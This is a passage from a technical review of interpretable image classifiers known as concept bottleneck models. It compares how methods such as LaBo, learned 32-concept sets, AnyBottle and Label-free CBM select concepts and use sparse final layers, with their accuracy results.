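where T(c) is the text vector of concept c. This is a weighted average of text vectors in which every weight is positive. A linear probe can give a class any vector at all, so each LaBo class vector comes from a narrower family. In the tiger example from the start, the missing mane added 0.4 to the tiger's score. LaBo can't give a concept a negative weight, so a missing mane can only help the tiger by lowering the lion's score more than the tiger's.

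LaBo's predictions are less restricted than its individual class vectors, because only the differences between class scores determine the prediction. Shrinking the class vectors u_y of any linear probe without constants by the same small factor t, then adding the average text vector m to each, gives a classifier with vectors m + t u_y. This classifier ranks the classes exactly as the probe does, because m adds the same amount to every class score. If the text vectors extend around m in every direction of the embedding space and t is small enough, each m + t u_y is a weighted average of text vectors with positive weights, so LaBo could make the same predictions as the probe.

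This requires more concepts than the embedding has dimensions. The 10,000 bird concepts outnumber the 768 dimensions of LaBo's default backbone, but the 500 concepts for CIFAR-10 don't. Either way, the scale of the class scores is limited, because each is an average that lies between the image's lowest and highest concept scores. Training normally rewards large differences between class scores, so this limit can affect which classifier LaBo learns.

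### How much the selection adds to accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared the full selection objective with four simpler rules, again averaging over the 11 datasets. One of these rules, "Similarity", selects the phrases with the highest average CLIP score on the class's images.

| Selection | 1-shot | 16-shot | Full data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 59.24% | 78.29% | 85.06% |
| Similarity | 54.59% | 77.32% | 84.88% |
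| Coverage only | 59.73% | 78.90% | 85.60% |
| Discriminability only | 60.99% | 77.90% | 85.31% |
| Both (LaBo) | 63.03% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

LaBo's selection beats a random choice by 3.8 points with one image per class and by 0.65 points with all the data. The random phrases also come from GPT-3's list for the right class, so they are much better than random words. Choosing by similarity does worst in every setting, probably because it picks many versions of the same description and features that similar classes share. Yang and colleagues conclude that selecting for either discriminability or variety alone beats random selection, but with 16 images per class, discriminability alone does slightly worse than random.

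Some of the one-shot lead may come from tuning the weights α and β, which a random choice of concepts doesn't have. Yang and colleagues chose them for each dataset and number of shots on a development set, which for the birds has 2,000 labelled photographs, or ten per species.

The quality of GPT-3's text, like the selection of concepts, matters more when there are few labelled images. On ImageNet with one image per class, accuracy was 51.1% with the largest version of GPT-3 and 43.1% with the smallest. With all the training data, both versions gave 84.0%. A final layer trained on enough labelled images can evidently make up for a weaker set of phrases.

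With full training data, selection can matter more if the concept set is small. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) mostly allows about two concepts per class. Its model is a decision tree built from CLIP's embeddings, and each branching point has its own concepts. The paper selects concepts with the Lasso, which trains a linear classifier on the concept scores while penalizing the absolute values of the weights, and keeps the concepts with the largest total weight.

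| Dataset | Lasso | LaBo's submodular objective | Orthogonality | Similarity | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 87.18% | 79.31% | 83.79% | 81.25% |
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 85.44% | 83.29% | 77.51% | 80.85% | 81.79% |
| Birds | 65.79% | 59.71% | 61.63% | 52.08% | 57.54% |

LaBo's objective beats random selection on all three datasets, and the Lasso beats LaBo's objective by two to six points. One likely reason is that the Lasso estimates what a concept adds to a classifier that already uses the others, while D(c) rates each phrase separately. On the bird dataset, even orthogonality, which favours phrases with dissimilar text vectors, does better than LaBo's objective. Wang and Paschke ran the comparison inside their own tree model, so the results may favour the rule they designed for that model.

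### What people made of the selected concepts

Yang and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge the concepts of models trained on all the data. For each dataset, they took the five highest-weighted concepts from each of 20 random classes. Three workers per concept looked at 12 images, including two controls from other classes, and picked the ones the concept described.

For factuality, the other ten images were photographs of the concept's class, so a high value means that the phrase describes the class correctly. For groundability, they were the ten images that CLIP scored highest for the phrase, so a high value means that CLIP's scores match people's judgments of what the phrase looks like.

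| Average over 11 datasets | LaBo | Random selection | No language prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% | 14.1% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% | 20.2% |

LaBo's concept selection improves factuality by an average of only 0.4 points on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, and random selection does better on five of them. The language prior has a much clearer effect on factuality. Without it, high weights can more easily go to phrases that GPT-3 wrote for other classes.

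Groundability falls by more than a third with LaBo's selection, and it is lower than with random selection on nine of those ten datasets. On human actions it is 8.1%, compared with 29.9% for random selection. Yang and colleagues suggest that their objective favours more specific and varied phrases, which CLIP finds harder to match to images. The discriminability term could also be a direct cause, because it rewards any phrase whose CLIP scores single out a few classes, even if CLIP is responding to something other than what the phrase describes. For example, one of the top concepts for the "barbeton daisy" (the dataset's spelling) is "named after the city of barberton". This isn't visible in a photograph, but the name may well help CLIP to recognise the flower.

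Both measures are low in absolute terms. Workers judged that LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts fit only about a quarter of the images of the right class. The tiny CIFAR images partly explain this, but factuality was still only 28% on the bird photographs. Workers also judged that a concept fit, on average, between one and two of the ten images CLIP ranked highest for it. A high concept score in LaBo is therefore weak evidence that the image shows what the phrase describes.

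### Keeping other classes' concepts out

Every LaBo class has a positive weight on every concept, including those written for other classes. One of the top three concepts for the horse class in CIFAR-10 is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which is clearly a feature of trucks. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, prevents such mixing by scoring each class only on its own descriptions:

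z_y = Σ_a w_{y,a} s_{y,a}

Here a runs over the attributes that all classes share, such as colour, size and tail, and s_{y,a} is the image's score on class y's description of attribute a. GPT-4o derives the attributes from LaBo's phrases and writes any missing descriptions. There are 37 attributes for the birds and 55 for ImageNet. The method also trains an extra input to CLIP's image encoder for each attribute, so that the encoder produces a separate image vector for each one.

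With 16 training images per class on a subset of each dataset's classes, the new model reached 91.9% accuracy on birds and 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.9% and 71.7% for LaBo. It did worse than LaBo on aircraft types, at 38.7% compared with 42.9%. The separate image vectors raised average accuracy over nine datasets from 74.0% to 77.2%. The shared attributes also let the model recognize classes it wasn't trained on, by using attribute weights from classes with similar names. This worked well for unseen ImageNet classes, with 73.9% accuracy, but poorly for unseen birds, with 27.8%.

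Descriptions can be uninformative even when each class uses only its own. The top concept for the aircraft class 727-200 begins "a variant of the Boeing 727 series", which restates most of the class name. The black-footed albatross and the Laysan albatross share the same top concept, a medium to large seabird with a certain wingspan, so that concept can't explain how the model tells them apart. LaBo's discriminability term should penalize a phrase that fits both birds equally well.

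Wang and Paschke's tree separates concepts by group instead of by class. In their comparison, an ordinary bottleneck used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for a photograph of a cat. The tree confines such concepts to the vehicle branch, but it still made mistakes within a branch, such as using "orange streaks" for a belted kingfisher that had none.

LaBo's coverage term favors concepts that are representative of GPT-3's list, even if much of the list describes features that rarely appear in the images. Such features should score low under the reconstruction-based selection in *Concepts from Representations*.

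LaBo uses language only to set the starting values of its concept weights, but the model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computes a class's weights from its name, using a second concept layer attached to CLIP's text encoder. The model sets negative concept values to zero for both the image and the class name, so a concept can only add to a class's score, as in LaBo. Because the weights come from text, a user can add a class by typing its name. The model's accuracy averaged 3.94 points below CLIP's after training on the target dataset and 9.84 points below without that training.

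## How few concepts are enough: learning a small shared set

LaBo uses 10,000 concepts to classify 200 bird species, far too many for anyone to check. Yan and colleagues tried to classify the same species with only 32 concepts, shared by all the species. Their method learns 32 vectors that are useful for the task, then replaces each one with a phrase that GPT-3 wrote.

### Three ways to count concepts

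"Few concepts" can refer to three different numbers. The first is the total number of concepts in the bottleneck, which is how many a person has to read to know everything the model can use. The second is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a given class, which determines the length of a full explanation of that class. The third is the number used for one image, which can be smaller still if the model ignores concepts with low scores.

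Limiting a model to eight concepts per image can give a very different accuracy from limiting it to eight in total. In one test, Yan and colleagues scored each image on GPT-3's whole list, kept only the eight highest scores, and trained a linear layer on those. This model, which can use a different eight for every image, reached 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 34.8% for a bottleneck with a fixed set of eight. On the birds the difference was smaller (36.0% against 31.7%), and with 32 concepts the fixed set was more accurate (60.3% against 49.4%). One possible reason is that a fixed set also keeps the low scores, which contain information about what a bird lacks.

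In principle, a bottleneck with only eight yes-or-no concepts could distinguish 200 species, because eight such concepts have 256 combinations. Eight real concepts would distinguish far fewer, because they don't divide the species evenly and independently and because CLIP's scores are noisy.

### Learning vectors, then swapping them for phrases

The method starts with K free vectors e_1, …, e_K in CLIP's embedding space. It compares each image with every vector, feeds the K results to a linear classifier, and trains the vectors and classifier together on the class labels. At this stage the vectors don't stand for anything in particular.

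Left alone, they could end up in a part of the space where no phrase lies. The training loss therefore includes a penalty:

cross-entropy + λ Σ_j √((e_j − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e_j − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the candidate phrases' text vectors and S is their covariance matrix. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far e_j is from the mean relative to how much the phrases vary in that direction. This distance is smallest at the mean itself, so the penalty only keeps a vector in the general region of the phrases and doesn't pull it towards any particular one.

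On the bird images, the penalty raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.3% with 32 concepts and from 60.7% to 64.3% with 64. With 8 or 16 concepts, the model did slightly better without the penalty, and the best published results for those sizes are without it.

After training, the method matches each learned vector, in order, to the unused phrase with the most similar text vector. It then discards the learned vectors, computes CLIP's scores for the chosen phrases, and retrains the linear layer on those scores.

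Replacing a learned vector with its nearest phrase can lower accuracy because the phrase's text vector may still point in a noticeably different direction. For example, if the learned vector is (1, 0) and the nearest phrase's text vector is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8.

| Photograph | Embedding | Score on learned vector | Score on phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species A, in sunlight | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.66 |
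| Species A, in shade | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Species B, in sunlight | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Species B, in shade | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The learned vector separates the species perfectly, but the phrase's score also depends on lighting. Species B in sunlight scores higher than species A in shade, so no threshold on this score can separate the two. Retraining the linear layer helps only if another concept in the set measures lighting, which is more likely in a larger set.

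Yan and colleagues also trained a black-box reference with two linear layers and K units between them, essentially the first stage without the penalty or the swap. It was more accurate than the named concepts, but they found that the gap was small for large K and that a stronger image–text model could narrow it.

### Results with 32 concepts

The experiments covered eight datasets: the birds, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 397 animal classes of ImageNet, and collections of food, flowers, pets and cars. All the main comparisons used GPT-3's phrases, CLIP ViT-B/32 as the backbone, and an ordinary linear final layer. LaBo selects the same number of concepts for each class, so it can't use fewer concepts than there are classes.

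| Dataset | Concepts in total | LaBo's selection | Learned selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (200 classes) | 32 | – | 60.27% |
| | 200 | 60.93% | 63.88% |
| | 400 | 62.61% | 64.05% |
| Flowers (102 classes) | 32 | – | 80.88% |
| | 102 | 80.98% | 87.26% |
| | 204 | 86.76% | 89.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | – | 77.47% |
| | 10 | 78.11% | 80.09% |
| | 20 | 84.84% | 87.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | – | 73.31% |
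| | 100 | 75.10% | 75.12% |
| | 200 | 76.94% | 77.29% |

On the bird and flower datasets, 32 learned concepts perform about as well as LaBo with one concept per class. When both methods use the same number of concepts, the learned ones clearly outperform LaBo's on the flower dataset but barely do so on CIFAR-100.

Yan and colleagues describe the 32-concept result on the birds as close to what 10,000 concepts achieve, which seems generous, since their own model reached 67.6% with 512 concepts, about seven points more than with 32. The gap is similar on a stronger backbone, CLIP ViT-L/14, where 32 concepts gave 75.0% and LaBo's 10,000 gave 81.9% in Yang and colleagues' experiments, though the two training set-ups differ. A list that fits on a page may well be worth losing seven points of accuracy, but the loss is not negligible.

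The backbone matters more here than the number of concepts. With 32 concepts, accuracy on the birds ranged from 56.1% with CLIP's ResNet-50 to 82.6% with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a much larger open model. The number of concepts needed for 200 species therefore depends on the backbone.

### Simpler ways to choose, and human attributes

Yan and colleagues compared their method with four simpler rules for choosing phrases. Uniform sampling picks phrases at random from GPT-3's list. K-means groups the text vectors into K clusters and takes the phrase nearest each centre. SVD finds the K directions in which the text vectors are largest overall and takes the phrase closest to each. The similarity rule takes the phrases with the highest average CLIP score over all images.

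| Selection | Birds, 8 | Birds, 32 | CIFAR-100, 8 | CIFAR-100, 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sampling | 7.02% | 40.58% | 28.07% | 64.34% |
| K-means | 16.83% | 32.76% | 25.39% | 64.41% |
| SVD | 6.52% | 35.83% | 29.06% | 64.99% |
| Similarity | 4.73% | 18.00% | 26.75% | 62.79% |
| Learned | 31.67% | 60.27% | 34.77% | 66.30% |

With 32 concepts, learned selection beats random selection by about 20 points on the bird dataset but by only one or two on CIFAR-100. Many phrases about birds fit most species, so a few chosen at random are unlikely to distinguish one species from another. CIFAR-100 mixes trees, furniture and fish, which can be distinguished with almost any varied set of phrases. Choosing concepts by similarity does worst on the bird dataset, as in LaBo's tests.

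The learned method uses class labels to choose concepts, but none of these rules do. A fairer comparison would be with a selection rule that also uses the labels, such as the Lasso, which outperformed LaBo's objective in Wang and Paschke's decision-tree experiments.

The comparison with human-designed attributes used all 312 in the bird dataset, from which Koh and colleagues took their 112. A linear classifier on the annotators' yes-or-no labels reached 47.4% accuracy. Replacing those labels with CLIP's scores for the same attributes raised accuracy to 52.6%, and 312 of GPT-3's phrases gave 65.2%. Sixteen learned phrases gave 48.6%, slightly more than the annotators' labels for all 312 attributes.

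These results show that the annotators' labels are noisy, but are weaker evidence that GPT-3 chooses better concepts than people do. A CLIP score is a continuous number, so it can contain information beyond the named attribute that a yes-or-no label can't. Yan and colleagues also chose the smaller sets of human attributes by total annotator confidence, which probably favours common ones, much as the similarity rule does. With 32 attributes chosen this way, accuracy using the annotators' confidence scores was below 10%.

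### What gets into the set

A list of 32 concepts is short enough to read in full, and doing so reveals some redundancy. Six of the 32 bird concepts mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". The car list contains "chrome grille with the Chevrolet logo" twice, differing only by a capital letter, so one of its 32 places is probably wasted. The rule against reusing a phrase doesn't prevent this, because two similar vectors can receive different versions of the same description.

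The list for the ImageNet animals includes "Saint Bernards are large dogs", "Kerry blue terriers are from Ireland" and "the breed name (elkhound)". A concept that names a class is especially wasteful in a small shared set if it helps to identify only one of the 397 animals.

Crowd workers found the learned concepts somewhat more useful than random ones. Yan and colleagues showed them pairs of four-concept sets for CIFAR-10, one learned and one random, and asked which set was more useful for telling the classes apart. The workers chose the learned set 31.6% of the time and the random set 19.0%, and called the rest ties.

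A small set also makes errors easier to correct by hand. In several examples, changing one CLIP score by 0.03 fixed a wrong prediction. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often a single correction works.

### The cost of a dense final layer

The final layer in Yan and colleagues' model is dense, so every class has a weight on every concept, which makes 6,400 weights for 32 concepts and 200 species. Although the small shared set reduces the total number of concepts, it doesn't shorten the explanations. A full explanation of one species involves all 32 concepts, about as many as in Label-free CBM, which aims for 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

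Most of those 32 concepts won't fit a given bird, yet they still affect its score. Raw CLIP scores are nearly always positive, so a concept with a large weight makes a large contribution even when it is absent from the image. Srivastava and colleagues found that some of this model's explanations cited concepts that didn't match the photograph, which they attribute to the limited number of concepts. If no concept in the set describes a bird's most obvious feature, the classifier has to combine concepts that fit less well.

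They also tested whether a class's top concepts explain the model's predictions. On the bird images, they set all but the five largest weights for each class to zero. This changed 98% of the predictions of Yan and colleagues' model, compared with 81% for LaBo and 49% for Label-free CBM. The top five concepts would therefore be a misleading explanation of Yan and colleagues' model.

In another test, Srivastava and colleagues allowed each method an average of five concepts per class. Yan and colleagues' method has a dense final layer, in which every class uses every concept, so it could meet that limit only with five concepts in total. Its accuracy on the birds was 3.6%, against 25.4% for a model with a random concept layer and a sparse final layer. But the random layer had 512 outputs, from which each class could use a different five, so the two models had the same number of concepts per class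 but very different totals. The 3.6% also looks low next to Yan and colleagues' own results of 24.3% with eight concepts on the same CLIP ResNet-50 backbone and 13.0% with four on ViT-B/32.

### Diminishing returns

Yang and colleagues varied the number of concepts that LaBo selects for each class and averaged the accuracy over 11 datasets.

| Concepts per class | 1-shot | 16-shot | Full data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
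| 1 | 41.89% | 69.61% | 78.95% |
| 5 | 52.54% | 75.62% | 83.83% |
| 10 | 58.00% | 77.43% | 84.66% |
| 25 | 61.72% | 79.04% | 85.26% |
| 50 | 63.03% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

With all the training data, LaBo gains almost five points when it goes from one concept per class to five, but less than half a point from 25 to 50. With one image per class, going from one concept per class to 50 adds 21 points. With so little data, LaBo has to rely on its starting weights, and averaging over many descriptions probably helps cancel out CLIP's errors on individual phrases.

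Five concepts per class means 35 concepts for the seven types of skin lesion but 5,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a low number per class doesn't guarantee a list short enough for a person to read.

Human-labelled bottlenecks have diminishing returns too. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the 112 bird attributes in a fixed order and trained one model to predict the species from the first 8, 16, 24, 32, 64 or all 112. Each new attribute in the order is the one with the highest value of

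I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the attributes c′ already chosen

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reveals about another, and y is the class. The first term favours informative attributes, and the second penalises those that repeat earlier ones. Accuracy was 40.9% with eight attributes, 71.8% with 32 and 73.2% with all 112.

On LAD, another dataset with labelled attributes, the same method reached 35.4% accuracy with 32 concepts, 94.6% with 128 and 97.9% with 256. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network using human concept labels, so their accuracies aren't comparable with those of the CLIP-based models. But their results show that a number of concepts that is enough for the bird dataset can be far too small for another.

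### AnyBottle: adding concepts until the gap closes

Choosing K in advance means guessing how many concepts a task needs. *AnyBottle*, from October 2026, describes a method that adds concepts one at a time until the bottleneck roughly matches its black-box reference network, called the teacher. The bottleneck and the teacher use the same frozen backbone, a modified CLIP ViT-B/16. The candidate concepts are the 8,192 features of a sparse autoencoder, which are not yet named at this point.

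Suppose the bottleneck already contains a set of concepts. The method fits the teacher's outputs as closely as it can with a linear combination of those concepts and a constant. The remaining error is a matrix R with one row per image and one column per class. Each candidate j then gets the score

‖c_jᵀ R‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists the candidate's activations on all the images. The score is high if the candidate tends to be active on images where the current concepts miss the teacher's output in a consistent direction.

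The method scores only a shortlist of candidate features. To build the shortlist, it takes the 200 images with the largest errors, looks for patches that matter to the teacher's prediction but not to the bottleneck's, and selects features that are strongly active in those patches. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain feature that improved the recognition of chainsaws, and the fifteenth added a small-sphere feature that helped with golf balls.

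The table compares the full method with random selection. The gap is the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, with every class weighted equally.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Gap | Concepts, random selection | Gap, random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
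| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

The number of classes is a poor guide to the number of concepts needed, since classifying seven types of skin lesion took more concepts than classifying 102 types of flower. Except on skin lesions, selecting concepts at random is about as accurate as the full method but needs more than twice as many concepts on average, so careful selection mainly makes the bottleneck smaller.

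The method needs fewer concepts partly because it adapts the candidates before selecting from them. It fine-tunes the autoencoder on each dataset so that the teacher's predictions change little when it uses the rebuilt embeddings. Without this step, Imagenette needed 81 concepts instead of 34, and the gap on skin lesions was 12.4 points instead of 2.2. Using activation strength also reduces the number needed. When concepts could only be present or absent, Imagenette needed 90 and the flowers dataset 335.

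### Using fewer concepts on easy images

After selecting the concepts, *AnyBottle* retrains the final layer with nested dropout. At each training step, it draws a random number l, keeps the first l concepts it found, and sets the rest to zero. This trains the classifier to predict whether it is given the first few concepts or the full set. The same final layer then works for any number of concepts, whereas Chen and colleagues' main model needs a separate layer for each number.

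For a new image, the model can add concepts in order and stop when its confidence passes a threshold. An image of a gorilla needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence and one of a boxer dog needed three, counting only concepts active in the image. An image of a polar bear needed five to reach 50% and 14 to reach 95%. These are single examples, and the model would also stop early if it were confident in a wrong answer.

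Across whole test sets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the full bottleneck's accuracy on Imagenette, the dog breeds, and the mixed animals and machines. On the skin lesions, it took 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than 270 to reach 98%.

In the last step, a vision-language model names the features. It acts as an agent, editing and generating images to test what activates each feature before proposing a name. This would be hard to do for 8,192 features but is feasible for a few dozen. Naming the features last also avoids the loss that Yan and colleagues' method incurs when it replaces vectors with phrases, because the classifier keeps using the original features. But a name can be wrong without affecting accuracy. In Imagenette, the agent named one feature after a fuel nozzle, although several of the images that activated it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. *AnyBottle*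 recommends that a person check the names and warns that a bottleneck built to match a teacher will copy any shortcuts the teacher has learned.

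## Sparse final layers and what they cost in accuracy

Label-free CBM puts thousands of concepts in the bottleneck but lets each class depend on only a few dozen of them. Without that limit, the final layer of the ImageNet model would have about 4.5 million weights, one for each concept-class pair. A person checking a single class would have to read over 4,500 weights. Reading only the ten largest could mislead, because thousands of small contributions can add up to more than those ten.

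For example, a dense version of Oikarinen and colleagues' model misclassified a photograph of a toy poodle. The ten largest contributions, which include "a marshmallow" and "a person in a lab coat", account for almost none of the class score, and the other 4,512 concepts account for the rest.

The sparse version has 34,550 non-zero weights, or about 35 per class. Its top five concepts often account for 60–70% of a prediction, compared with a few percent in the dense version. Its weights can also be read as rough rules. For example, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colours count towards "orange" and yellow colours towards "lemon".

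### The elastic net penalty

To get these zeros, Oikarinen and colleagues train the final layer by minimising

Σ_i CE(W_F s(x_i) + b, y_i) + λ R(W_F)

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, y_i is the class of image i, and R is the elastic net penalty:

R(W) = α Σ |w| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ w²

Both sums run over all the weights. The parameter λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to classification errors, so a larger λ makes more weights zero. The parameter α divides the penalty between the weights' absolute values and their squares. Setting α to 1 gives the Lasso, and setting it to 0 gives ridge regression, which shrinks weights but doesn't make them zero. Label-free CBM uses α = 0.99 and chooses λ so that each class has 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

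A single weight is enough to show where the zeros come from. Suppose its best value without a penalty is z, and the loss grows as (w − z)²/2 when it moves away from there. With the penalty, the best value is

w = sign(z) × max(|z| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.99, any weight whose unpenalised value is below 0.198 becomes zero, so 0.15 becomes 0, while 1 becomes 0.80. With α = 0, the same two weights become 0.125 and 0.83. The sparse penalty can therefore lower accuracy by removing small weights and by shrinking the large ones that remain.

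The squared part matters when concepts are correlated. If two concepts always have the same score, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as two weights of 0.5. The sum of absolute values is 1 either way, but the sum of squares is lower when the weight is shared. According to Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, this makes highly correlated features become non-zero together as λ falls. But at α = 0.99, the squared part is so small that it does little more than break ties. Training may keep one of two near-synonyms and drop the other because of a slight difference in their scores, so a zero weight is not evidence that a concept is irrelevant to the class.

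Post-hoc CBM uses the same kind of penalty, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide it by the number of concepts times the number of classes, so the values of λ in the two papers aren't comparable.

### How GLM-SAGA fits the layer

Wong and colleagues wanted to debug ordinary networks by replacing their last layer with a sparse one. Existing elastic net solvers were too slow for this on large image collections, so they wrote a faster one, GLM-SAGA, which Label-free CBM also uses.

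The solver fits a series of models, known as the regularisation path, using 100 values of λ. It starts with a λ just large enough to make every weight zero, then lowers it in steps to a thousandth of that value. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time. The user then picks the model with the right balance of sparsity and accuracy.

For each λ, the solver works through the training images in small batches. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. To reduce the noise, the solver keeps a record of the last gradient it computed for every image. If g is the new gradient for the batch, g′ is the recorded one for the same images, and ḡ is the average over all recorded gradients, the update is

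w ← w − γ (g − g′ + ḡ)

where γ is the step size. The solver then applies the shrinking formula to every weight, with λ multiplied by γ, and this step produces the exact zeros. Recording full gradients for over a million images would take too much memory. But in a linear model, the gradient for one image is just the prediction error for each class multiplied by the image's features, so the solver only needs to record the errors.

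GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on a GPU for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 2,048 features each. The established solver, glmnet, took 776 minutes on a CPU. With only 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes to GLM-SAGA's 9. On ImageNet, GLM-SAGA needed about six hours for the full regularization path.

A post-hoc bottleneck has to fit its sparse layer to the features the frozen backbone provides. *Take 5* (2023) removes this restriction for ordinary classifiers by using GLM-SAGA to help select a varied set of features, then fine-tuning them to suit the sparse layer.

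### Separating the two losses

Label-free CBM loses accuracy both by predicting through concepts and by using a sparse final layer. Oikarinen and colleagues trained it with sparse and dense final layers, so the two losses can be measured separately. They also fitted a sparse layer directly to the backbone's features, with the same 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class as the sparse CBM.

| Dataset | Standard model | Dense bottleneck | Sparse bottleneck | Lost to concepts | Lost to sparsity | Sparse layer on raw features |
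| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 87.50% | 86.40% | 1.30 | 1.10 | 82.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 67.93% | 65.13% | 2.17 | 2.80 | 58.34% |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.70% | 74.25% | 74.31% | 2.45 | −0.06 | 75.96% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 48.25% | 43.68% | 0.31 | 4.57 | 38.46% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.09% | 71.95% | 2.04 | 2.14 | 74.35% |

On ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets, the losses are about equal. On Places365, almost all of the loss comes from sparsity, possibly because two photographs of the same kind of scene can share few objects, so 30 concepts may not cover a class.

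On the bird dataset, sparsity doesn't reduce accuracy. The sparse model leads by 0.06 points, which is too small to be meaningful because its accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.29 points between training runs. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the lack of a loss to overfitting in the dense model, which has 211 final-layer weights per species but only about 30 training photographs for each. The sparsity penalty limits overfitting, and this seems to make up for the information lost with the deleted concepts. The proportion of concepts that each class keeps can't explain the result, because that proportion is higher on CIFAR-10 and sparsity still lowers accuracy there by a point.

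The small loss of accuracy from using concepts is weak evidence that the concept scores are meaningful, because a dense layer over enough concepts can imitate almost any linear classifier on the same embedding, whatever the concepts are. Oikarinen and colleagues instead compare their sparse bottleneck with the sparse layer on raw features, and conclude that the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy. This is true on three of the five datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Places365, where the bottleneck is ahead by 6.8 and 5.2 points. It is behind by 1.7 points on the bird dataset and 2.4 on ImageNet.

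The backbones probably explain this pattern. For the birds and ImageNet, the backbone had already learned to recognise the same classes, so a few of its features may be enough to identify each one. For the other three datasets, the backbone was CLIP or a network trained on ImageNet. Its features weren't trained for these classes, so identifying a class may take a combination of hundreds of them. The concept layer computes such combinations before the sparse layer selects among them. The score for "snow", for example, can depend on every feature in the embedding, but it is a single input to the sparse layer.

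The effect of concepts on accuracy depends on whether the final layer has to be sparse. On CIFAR-100, using concepts lowers accuracy by 2.2 points when the layer is dense and raises it by 6.8 points when it is sparse. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern with about 30 concepts per class. The standard model was the most accurate on every dataset, and its sparse version did poorly.

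### Counting effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose the number of effective concepts (NEC) as a common measure of sparsity. It is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC(W_F) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j 1[(W_F)_ij ≠ 0]

The term in the sum is 1 if class i has a non-zero weight on concept j and 0 otherwise. If a model has two classes, one using three concepts and the other seven, its NEC is 5. A dense layer's NEC is the total number of concepts.

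The VLG-CBM paper recommends comparing models at a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts. It also reports the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. To reach a given NEC, its procedure computes the regularisation path, takes the model with the closest NEC, and deletes that model's smallest weights until the NEC is exact.

Yan and colleagues' dense layer can't meet the limit this way, so their bottleneck had only five concepts in total. For LaBo, Srivastava and colleagues kept the concepts and their scores but trained a new sparse final layer. The new layer omits the softmax and the starting weights from GPT-3, so the result reflects LaBo's concepts more than its published design.

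Every design in the table uses CLIP's ResNet-50 as its backbone. Each cell gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5, followed by the average accuracy over the six levels. The random layer has untrained weights and 512 to 4,096 outputs, depending on the dataset.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 67.6 / 77.5 | 29.5 / 47.2 | 18.0 / 39.6 | 25.4 / 40.1 |
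| Yan and colleagues | 53.7 / 69.0 | 14.6 / 36.7 | 3.8 / 26.7 | 3.6 / 15.3 |
| LaBo | 78.7 / 82.1 | 44.8 / 55.2 | 24.3 / 45.5 | 42.0 / 59.3 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1 / 85.4 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 52.9 / 62.2 | 31.4 / 52.7 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 / 88.6 | 65.7 / 66.5 | 59.7 / 62.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |

Ranking models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC) can give a very different order from ranking them by published accuracy. On ImageNet, LaBo has a published accuracy of about 84% and Label-free CBM has 72%, though LaBo uses a much stronger backbone. With the same backbone and an NEC of 5, Label-free CBM is more than twice as accurate as LaBo, because five phrases per class can't average out CLIP's errors nearly as well as the thousands that the published version of LaBo uses.

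The ranking on ImageNet also depends on the NEC chosen, and so on how many concepts a reader is willing to check. VLG-CBM leads Label-free CBM by 6.9 points at an NEC of 5 but by only 0.5 points averaged over all six levels. These figures imply that Label-free CBM leads on average over the five higher levels, from 10 to 30, with about 64.1% against about 63.3% for VLG-CBM.

### What accuracy at a low NEC can show

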